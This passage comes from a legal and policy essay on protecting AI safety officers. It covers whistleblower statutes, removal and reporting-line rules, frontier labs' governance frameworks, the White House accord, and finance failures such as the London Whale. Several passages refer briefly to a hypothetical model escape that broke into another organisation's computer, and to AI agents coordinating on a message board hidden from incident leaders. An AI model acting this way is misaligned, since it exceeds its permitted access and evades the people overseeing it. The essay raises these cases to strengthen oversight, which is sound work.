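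The Directive's main weakness for this subject is its geographic reach. Each member state applies it through national law, which helps an officer employed in Dublin or Paris. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might report to the AI Office if no expert American body exists to hear them. An officer in San Francisco could do so, but a Californian court would not apply the Directive, and the AI Office is not on section 1107.1's list of recipients.

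The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further for companies that have signed it. As one sign of a healthy risk culture, it mentions not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models. This covers information about dangers as well as breaches, but it is an example in a voluntary code and gives workers no legal basis to sue.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

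No U.S. federal law protects AI employees specifically. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the bill of that name. The bill would protect reports of federal violations related to AI and reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. A whistleblower could report to a supervisor, a colleague with power to investigate, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation.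 The company could not enforce an agreement to take the dispute to private arbitration.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, which they have not found in any other federal whistleblower law. Under that wording, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence. In the invented case, the company responded to the escape by blaming the network and fixing a setting, and the officer and the training lead disagree about whether that was appropriate.

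They also propose a fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for retaliation, protection for outside evaluators, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. Another proposal concerns shares that employees don't yet fully own, which the bill does not mention. These may make up much of a senior employee's pay, so double back pay could miss the larger part of the loss. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement in 2024. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

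These authors support the bill and work on behalf of AI whistleblowers, so they list only the gaps that leave whistleblowers underprotected. Employers would no doubt identify others.

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

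In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess. This procedure avoids a long debate, but one senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about another bill. The attempt seems to have failed, since Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, Grassley will have to introduce it again.

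### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft

The other federal text is section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. It resembles Grassley's bill in whom it covers, where they may report and what remedies they can get. An employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days.

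Section 113 differs in what people may report. It defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law related to AI, and leaves out dangers. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under a statute written for federal civil servants, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court might conclude that Congress meant to give AI workers the same protection, or might equally decide that a reference to rules for civil servants adds nothing for a private employee. An officer who reports a danger that doesn't violate federal law related to AI therefore can't be sure of being protected.

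This uncertainty is worse because the draft would also have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, since it applies to every industry. Section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that the ban overrode it. The officer might then lose California's protection for reporting a danger and gain only a doubtful federal one. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups objected to such federal bans on related grounds, arguing that whistleblower protection works only if there are meaningful AI laws whose violation people can report.

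The draft's sponsors have since split it into separate bills, and its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Saxena's summary of that bill covers publication duties, risk plans, incident reports and outside review but not whistleblowers, so it is unclear what happened to section 113.

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Section 113 (draft) |
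|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, directors, applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Federal AI violations; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; security vulnerabilities | Federal AI violations; possibly dangers |
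| Going public | Not protected | Protected in some cases | Not protected | Not protected |
| What the employee must prove | The report contributed to the harm | The report and the harm | The report contributed to the harm | The report contributed to the harm |
| Main remedies | Injunction and legal fees; damages not specified | Set by national law, including interim relief | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

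### When raising problems is the job

Most whistleblower laws seem to be written for an employee who discovers wrongdoing by chance and decides to report it. A safety officer raises problems regularly as part of the job, which causes several difficulties in applying these laws.

A court may decide that an officer's ordinary work is not whistleblowing. American civil servants whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing have faced a stricter test than their colleagues. They must show that an action against them was actual retaliation, not just that their disclosure contributed to it. A statement on Capitol Releases describes a bill by Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden to give them the usual test. In October 2025, the two senators also argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that existing law already entitles them to it.

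California avoids the problem in section 1102.5, which protects a report of a violation "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Section 1107.1 lacks these words, which would have settled whether it covers an officer's routine warnings about danger. A company could argue that the legislature left them out on purpose to exclude such warnings. The argument is weak, because section 1107.1 protects only people whose job involves these risks, and it would protect very little if it excluded their ordinary warnings.

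Even if the law covers the officer's warnings, it is hard to prove which of them led to a dismissal. When an officer raises forty concerns a year, there will always be a recent one, so the timing of a dismissal proves less than it would for an engineer who complained once. The company may also describe the same behaviour as bad performance. "Slow to approve", "difficult to work with" and "doesn't understand the product" could be fair criticisms, but people also say these things about officers who do the job well. An officer will have a better case if they record serious objections separately from routine comments and note the rule or danger involved.

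### Two American cases on internal reports

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had reported anything to the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act's anti-retaliation rule protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

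An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, protects internal reports at public companies, but it gives employees only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and does not double their back pay. The federal government had warned the Court that this reading of Dodd-Frank would expose lawyers and auditors, whose duties require them to report internally first. The Court replied that lawyers and auditors gain Dodd-Frank's protection as soon as they also inform the SEC. This gives a control officer an incentive to go to the regulator before giving colleagues a chance to fix the problem. SB 53 and both federal AI proposals avoid this by protecting internal reports from the start.

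Trevor Murray, the plaintiff in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), was closer to a safety officer. He wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his research. UBS dismissed him in February 2012. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a jury awarded him about $900,000.

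A federal appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury it must find that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, not that the employer meant to retaliate. This matters for safety officers because a manager who bears an officer no ill will can still remove them to get a model released.

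Murray's case returned to the appeals court, which overturned the verdict again in February 2025, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision in any way. The majority thought this too generous, because a report might tend to affect a decision without actually doing so, and it ordered a new trial. Murray still had no final victory thirteen years after his dismissal, even though the test was designed to favour employees.

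### Limits on awards to compliance staff

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected in a case with sanctions above $1 million. SEC rules generally bar people whose main duties are compliance or internal audit from claiming an award for information they learned through their work. The SEC did not want them to let violations grow, or to bypass the company's own controls, in the hope of a payment.

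Compliance staff can qualify for an award in three exceptional cases. The first two are when they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The third is when 120 days have passed since they gave the information to their supervisor or to a senior figure such as the chief legal officer. If those people evidently knew already, the 120 days run from when the employee learned of it. The SEC paid its first award to a compliance employee in 2014, giving them more than $300,000 after the company failed to act on an internal report within 120 days.

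The restrictions affect only eligibility for a whistleblower award. A compliance officer who goes to the SEC immediately has the same protection from retaliation as anyone else.

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers awards, so this question has not yet come up in AI law. If legislators add awards later, they should not copy the 120-day wait. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases about 110 days apart, so an officer who waited that long could see both the disputed model and its successor released. The exception for substantial injury would also need rewriting, since it covers harm to money and property but not to people.

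### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

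Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but acknowledge that this is nearly impossible to prove. The timing fits several explanations. OpenAI may have received a genuine complaint and acted on it, or somebody may have wanted her out and used the complaint as a reason. A third possibility is that the complaint was genuine but the company would have treated a less inconvenient executive more gently. In that case, her objections would have contributed to the dismissal, even if everyone involved sincerely believed they were dealing with misconduct.

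A court would want to know when the complaint arrived, who investigated it, whether the investigators knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. The company holds nearly all of this evidence, which is a good reason to give the employer the heavier burden of proof, as SB 53 does.

But SB 53 might not have helped her, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover children using an adult product, however serious the concern. She would probably have had to rely on section 1102.5, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break some law.

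OpenAI dismissed her within weeks, so the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose would have made more difference, provided her concerns counted as protected reports. An employee who expects to lose their job could file a report to gain three months' protection, but an employer should be able to overcome the presumption with a dated record of misconduct from before the report.

### Rules on removing the officer

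Financial law avoids some of these arguments about motive by taking the decision away from the officer's ordinary managers. Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function, broadly the directors who oversee the executives. A 2024 amendment, due to apply from January 2026, extends this to the heads of compliance and internal audit. European Banking Authority guidelines add that significant banks should promptly tell their supervisor about such a removal and the main reasons for it.

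Under the SEC's Rule 38a-1, only a mutual fund's board can remove the fund's chief compliance officer, and a majority of the independent directors must agree. The rule also bans misleading the officer.

None of these rules lists acceptable reasons for removal. A board can approve a bad dismissal if the chief executive persuades it that the officer is incompetent. But the chief executive has to make that argument to people who can question it, and the officer has a chance to tell them what happened.

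European data protection law instead restricts the reasons for dismissal. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for performing their tasks. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company dismissed its officer during a reorganisation in which it planned to outsource the work. German law permits an officer's dismissal only for a serious cause, and the company argued that this went further than the GDPR allowed. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the German rule, holding that member states may give officers extra protection, provided that an organisation can still remove one who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly.

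The Court also explained that, without such a national law, the GDPR only forbids dismissal for reasons connected with the officer's tasks. A genuine reorganisation can therefore still end the appointment, and an officer who suspects that the reorganisation is an excuse still has to argue about the employer's motive.

*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) added another limit to officers' protection from dismissal. The data protection officer in that case also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The Court held that a data protection officer may not hold a second role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, and left the national court to judge whether this one did. A company can therefore remove an officer over a real conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, a safety officer who also ran a product team should not be able to keep both jobs.

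SB 53, Grassley's bill and section 113 do not protect the post. In the invented case, a rule modelled on the banking directive would require the chief executive to ask the directors for approval before moving the officer. The request would come a week after the officer withdrew consent for a model, so someone on the board would probably ask why, and the directors would hear about the discarded run. A rule modelled only on the GDPR would leave the officer to prove in court, perhaps years later, that the move was a punishment.

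The company could try to get around the banking rule by keeping the officer in place but giving model approvals to somebody else. An AI version of the rule should therefore treat the loss of approval powers, or a large cut in staff or budget, as a removal that needs the board's consent. The rule should also cover anyone standing in for the officer. More junior staff who read the logs and run the checks would still be protected only for making reports, and for some of them that protection depends on how a court interprets "covered employee".

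## Reporting lines, company rules and who can enforce them

An officer's boss usually sets the officer's pay and budget, and is the first to hear when a colleague won't hand over a log. If that boss also runs the team waiting to launch the model, the officer's other protections are much weaker. The officer can demand the log, but a complaint about a refusal goes to somebody who doesn't want a delay and who also decides whether to investigate a misleading summary. The officer could go to a regulator instead, but few people would do that over one missing file.

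Suppose the officer and the training lead in the invented case both report to the head of research. The officer complains that the lead left out a discarded run. The head of research has promised the chief executive a coding agent by Friday and has worked with the lead for six years. The head of research may still handle the complaint properly, but an officer who also reports to the board doesn't have to rely on that.

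### Reporting lines at banks and mutual funds

The Federal Reserve's rule 12 CFR 252.33 applies to American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $100 billion in assets. Each must appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The CRO must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management. Someone from outside management must chair the committee, which must meet and receive the CRO's reports at least quarterly. The CRO's pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk, which would probably rule out a bonus based mainly on trading profits.

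The CRO needs to report to both the chief executive and the committee. A chief executive can order a trading desk to open its books the same day, which a committee of part-time directors cannot easily do. The committee matters when the chief executive is the one taking the risk. The rule gives the CRO no veto, so a CRO who loses an argument with the chief executive can only take it to the committee.

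At a mutual fund, the chief compliance officer (CCO) often works for the investment adviser that the CCO is supposed to watch. The SEC's Rule 38a-1 therefore requires the fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, to approve the CCO's appointment, pay and any removal. At least once a year, the CCO must meet separately with the independent directors and send the board a written report covering every compliance matter the directors would reasonably need to know about to do their job.

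An AI company could easily copy this separate meeting. Because it is already scheduled, the officer doesn't have to request a private meeting with directors, which would itself reveal that something is wrong. But an annual meeting would come too late for a launch that is days away, so the officer would also need the right to call the committee's chair at any time.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

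Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, after approving a Risk Report, to promptly send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The directors can therefore read the staff's criticisms of the report, though normally only after the decision. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

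Anthropic also gives staff several ways to report a breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. At least one recipient of these reports must be an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company has to investigate promptly, document what it finds, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. A rule change published in March 2026 lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. In the invented case, an engineer unsure about the discarded run might find that easier than making a formal complaint.

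Another useful rule requires Anthropic to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. If a report left out an important training run, one of those employees might notice.

The governance section of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't specify who appoints, supervises or may remove the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also doesn't expressly give the officer a right to access training records. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who took the post in October 2024, was already Anthropic's chief science officer. His seniority made him hard to ignore, but he was also partly checking research that he led. The EU's Code of Practice cites a risk executive without such a second role as an example of good practice.

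OpenAI gives its officers less formal power and its directors more. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the leaders who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice also appoint the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask the leadership for reports and information, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

The committee gained a firmer legal footing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both of them, and it gave several undertakings:

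- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives its information on AI safety and security.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

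The chair's right to information is stronger than anything Anthropic's policy gives its officer. But the chair at the time, Zico Kolter, is a university professor, and he depends on OpenAI's staff to recognise what counts as safety information. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, so they could not have told him about it. The undertakings give no equivalent right to the head of preparedness, who works on these questions every day.

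### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described looser arrangements in the frameworks they published in 2025. Before Google DeepMind deploys a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, a governance body such as its AGI Safety Council must find the case for the model's safety adequate. Meta's research and product teams assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards. xAI makes "risk owners" responsible for dealing with particular risks.

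| Company | Named officer or body | Information promised | Who can overrule them | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, colleagues' comments on them, reports of breaches | No rule for a disagreement with the chief executive; the board and trust must also approve some reports | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the trust |
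| OpenAI (2025) | Safety Advisory Group; Safety and Security Committee | For the group, reports on capabilities and safeguards; for the committee's chair, the company's safety and security information | The chief executive can overrule the group; the committee can halt a release | The leadership, on the group's advice; the undertakings limit changes to the committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | AGI Safety Council and other councils | Safety cases for models that reach a threshold | Not specified | Google |
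| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | Test results and assessments of remaining risk | Not specified | Meta |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | xAI |

At Meta, an officer would be trying to persuade the same leaders who approve the model. Meta may well have a separate officer, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether that officer could take an objection any higher.

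### Independent scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median company scored 20 per cent on governance. A company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. This gap was wider than for any other part of the frameworks, which suggests most companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying rules that others already have.

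Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto, because much of the language was discretionary.

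These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a powerful risk officer would score zero if its framework never mentioned one, and a company that ignored its own rules could still score well. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Siméon Campos, one of the paper's co-authors, helped write the risk management framework that the criteria follow, so a company with a different idea of good practice might dispute some of the marks, though it would have more trouble disputing a zero for a post its framework didn't mention.

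### The case for an internal audit function

Schuett proposes that frontier developers add an internal audit function, the third line they seem to lack. He distinguishes this from the looser use of "internal audit" for any check a company carries out on itself. A research team that reviews its own evaluations, however carefully, is not an internal audit function in his sense.

He gives three reasons for having internal auditors. They could find risk management practices that don't work, such as a form that everyone signs without reading. They could give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks than management's reports do. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer who doesn't trust their manager or thinks the safety officer is too close to the chief executive.

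In the invented case, auditors might compare the officer's file with the company's register of runs and tell the board that the file was incomplete, probably months after the approval. The audit would be useful for showing whether the omission was unusual. If directors learned that six of the last ten approvals had similar gaps, they would know that the problem was bigger than one training lead.

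Research from other industries gives the proposal some support. The studies Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in good auditors. Schuett also found no earlier study of the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers.

Schuett also acknowledges the drawbacks of internal audit. It slows work down, because engineers have to answer questions and produce records. Senior managers can capture the auditors, perhaps by influencing their budgets or offering them better jobs elsewhere in the company. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. An auditor with a background in accounting might read "network fault, fixed" in the register and not investigate further.

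Capture seems the most serious of these for an officer who needs an ally. The remedies are much the same as for the officer, including pay set by the board and private meetings with directors, and they help only if the directors want to hear bad news. The demand on engineers' time is easier to justify if auditors check a sample of approvals rather than all of them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

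The signatories of the 2026 White House AI accord agreed to four kinds of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They would monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended access to computer systems. They would also "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls as well. An independent committee of the board would oversee all this, and the staff who operate the controls would report to it, as would the company's own auditors and the outside ones.

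The direct route to a board committee is the most useful part for a safety officer. It would go further than what Meta and xAI described in 2025. But the accord doesn't specify what "empower" means. The four commitments don't give the internal team a right to open training records or require engineers to report an escape. They also don't set a penalty for misleading the team or protect a team member whom the company punishes.

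In the invented case, the internal team would depend on the lead's summary, just as the officer did. The board committee would receive reports from both the people who run the controls and those who check them, so it could compare two versions. But if both versions relied on the same summary, the committee would learn nothing by comparing them.

The internal team's role is also ambiguous. It has to ensure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. A team that does both has to assess its own fixes. A company could avoid this by splitting the tasks between two groups, but the accord doesn't require it.

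The companies also have much freedom over the outside assessment. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Company lawyers may therefore want the standards to be quite general.

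The main public sign of progress since then is a timetable. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and the White House announced that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are also to announce a process for introducing internal controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to have met by then to review compliance.

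These are still plans. They also seem to require less than the accord did, at least of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that already had safety teams, since forming a team is easier than empowering one. Better evidence would be a published charter listing the records the team may open, or a board committee's account of a disagreement it settled.

### When a company rewrites its rule

Companies can usually change their own safety rules. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this with plans the company expects to achieve and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead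 over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He says people who thought the old pause rule was unbreakable had misread it, though he accepts that it was easy to get that impression.

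Anthropic had issued nine versions of its framework by July 2026, five of them that year, and it publishes a log of what changed. Without a change log, outsiders have trouble telling sensible revisions from weakened commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

Suppose a developer's published framework requires the officer's approval before the company uses a model internally. The officer refuses on Monday, the chief executive changes "approve" to "advise on" in the framework on Tuesday, and engineers start using the model on Wednesday. Five areas of law might help the officer.

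### SB 53 and the published framework

If the engineers had started on Monday night, before the company changed its rule, a large developer would probably have broken its duty under SB 53 to follow its published framework. By Wednesday, the company is following its new rule. The Act requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not find out until the model has been in use for a month. The Act does not give the state power to reject the justification.

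The company also chooses which promises go into the document the Act covers. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate document for SB 53. A rule about the Responsible Scaling Officer that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable under this duty. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it correctly wrote that companies would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, but these penalties also give companies a reason to put fewer commitments there.

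A small amendment would help by delaying any reduction in the officer's powers until 30 days after the company publishes the change. The chief executive could not then use such a change to get round Monday's refusal. The company would need an exception for real emergencies, and would have to explain publicly why it had used that exception.

### Contracts

A safety rule in a staff policy may be part of the employment contract, but this doesn't make it permanent. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that it would retrain or reassign them if their jobs disappeared, but it later ended the policy. California's Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy with no fixed end date after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without taking away benefits employees have already earned. A safety officer given one day's notice that such a rule was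 ending could argue that the notice was unreasonable, but the company could try again with longer notice.

An officer with bargaining power could ask for a signed contract with better protections, such as a fixed term, a direct line to the board, and a large payment if the company removed the approval power. The company could not change those terms without the officer's consent. It could still break the contract and pay compensation, since courts rarely order an employer to keep someone in a particular role.

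A contract with an outsider may be harder for the company to escape than its own rules. An investor, or a government department buying the model, could require the officer's approval and prompt notice of any change. The company would then need that party's consent to change the requirement. Most customers have little reason to ask for such a clause, and those who wanted the model quickly might agree to waive it.

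### Undertakings to attorneys general

OpenAI's undertakings are harder for the company to change because it gave them to public officials. OpenAI must give notice before significant changes to its governance, and the attorneys general could go to court if it removed the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

But the undertakings protect the committee rather than the officer. OpenAI plans to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, and it could take powers from the head of preparedness or the Safety Advisory Group while leaving the committee intact. The officer in the example would have to reach the committee before Wednesday, and the committee would have to be willing to use its power.

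Attorneys general could seek similar promises when they settle lawsuits with other companies. But they had unusual leverage over OpenAI because it was restructuring a business that a charity controlled, and they don't have that leverage over Meta or Google.

### Securities law

A company that tells investors no model goes into use without an independent officer's approval may commit securities fraud if it drops the rule and leaves the statement in place. The omission must matter to a reasonable investor, and investors generally have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. The law also covers private companies when they sell shares.

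Courts are less willing to treat general statements about values as promises. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), investors sued after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, which he had publicly supported. A federal appeals court held that the code was aspirational and did not amount to a claim that everyone was following it. A safety framework with specific procedures should be easier to sue over than an ethics code, but a general statement such as "We take safety seriously" would not be.

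A company can avoid the problem by telling investors about Tuesday's change. Securities law may therefore lead a company to disclose a rewrite, and some investors may object to it. But they cannot use this law to restore the officer's power, and any damages would go to the investors.

### Delaware's duties of oversight

Anthropic is a Delaware company, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors fail in either duty, but they seldom win because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

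*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the closest case to the officer's problem. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had for years received test results showing contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. Managers had discussed operations with the board and complied with some food regulations, but the court considered this insufficient because the directors had no system of their own for overseeing the company's most important risk.

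Senior executives also have this duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that they must watch for serious problems within their own areas and report them upwards. A head of research who knew that a model had broken into another organisation's computer and told nobody might have breached this duty. The training lead is probably too junior to have it.

The duty applies most clearly to breaches of law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, another judge refused to hold directors liable for failing to see that the bank was taking too much business risk. An AI company might argue that an unsafe but lawful model is also a business risk. SB 53 weakens this argument because a large developer that departs from its own framework now breaks the law. Its directors therefore need a way to find out when this happens. xAI's directors may not face this duty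 at all, since its parent company, SpaceX, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

Delaware law does not require a board to keep any particular safety rule. Directors who heard the safety officer's objection to changing a rule, approved the change anyway and kept another way of learning about the model's risks have probably met their duty, even if the decision was a bad one. They would be more likely to have breached that duty if they had changed the rule to stop the officer's objections from reaching them.

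Shareholders would need documents to prove this. Since Delaware amended its inspection law in 2025, they can usually get board minutes and papers, but emails are harder to get. An officer who objects should therefore send the objection to the board in writing before the vote. This is much easier for an officer who already reports to a board committee.

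## How well these rules have worked in finance

Banks and investment firms have been subject to many of these rules for years, so their record gives some idea of what the rules achieve. Three large failures are useful because investigators later reconstructed who knew what: JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses in 2012, the unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo, and Credit Suisse's loss on a client called Archegos in 2021. They aren't a fair sample, because nobody commissions a report when a risk officer stops a bad trade. These cases can therefore show how rules fail, but not how often they do.

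### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London lost $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders valued their own positions every day, and a valuation control group checked the values at the end of each month. The FCA fined the bank £137.6 million, and its *Final Notice* (2013) describes how the month-end check failed.

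As losses grew in February, the traders began choosing the most favourable prices they could defend. By mid-March they were deliberately misstating values on their managers' instructions. The internal report for 16 March showed a loss of $4 million, although the traders calculated that day that the portfolio's losses were understated by almost $500 million.

The control group had two employees, one of whom checked every portfolio outside Asia. He was a former trader with no formal training in valuation control, and he copied prices into a spreadsheet by hand. He discussed his results with the traders, who sent him other prices when they disliked the ones he had found. The group's managers heard several times that it needed more staff, but no money was available. The group corrected the portfolio's end-of-March value by only $17 million.

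In late April senior management ordered several reviews, because the bank was due to file its quarterly results on 10 May. The reviewers found most of the problem between them, but no single person put it together:

- JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded similar derivatives, valued the positions at $767 million less than the traders did. It told senior management on 28 April.
- Internal auditors calculated that the correction should have been $307 million instead of $17 million. They did not pass this on to senior management.
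- The controller's office asked the portfolio's managers directly whether they had favoured the most flattering prices. It received a reassuring answer and concluded that the values complied with accounting rules.
- Compliance staff in London had already listened to a recorded call about hiding losses, but thought it was about how to communicate them. Nobody told them about the reviews, so they had no reason to think again.

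In the third of these reviews, a direct question did not bring out the truth in time. The bank filed its results before anyone disproved the answer.

Some JPMorgan executives were reluctant to sign the internal certifications that supported those signed by the chief executive and chief financial officer, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013). The bank admitted that senior management had not adequately told the board's audit committee about this, or about the control group's weaknesses, before it filed its first-quarter report. In July 2012 it cut its reported income for that quarter by $459 million.

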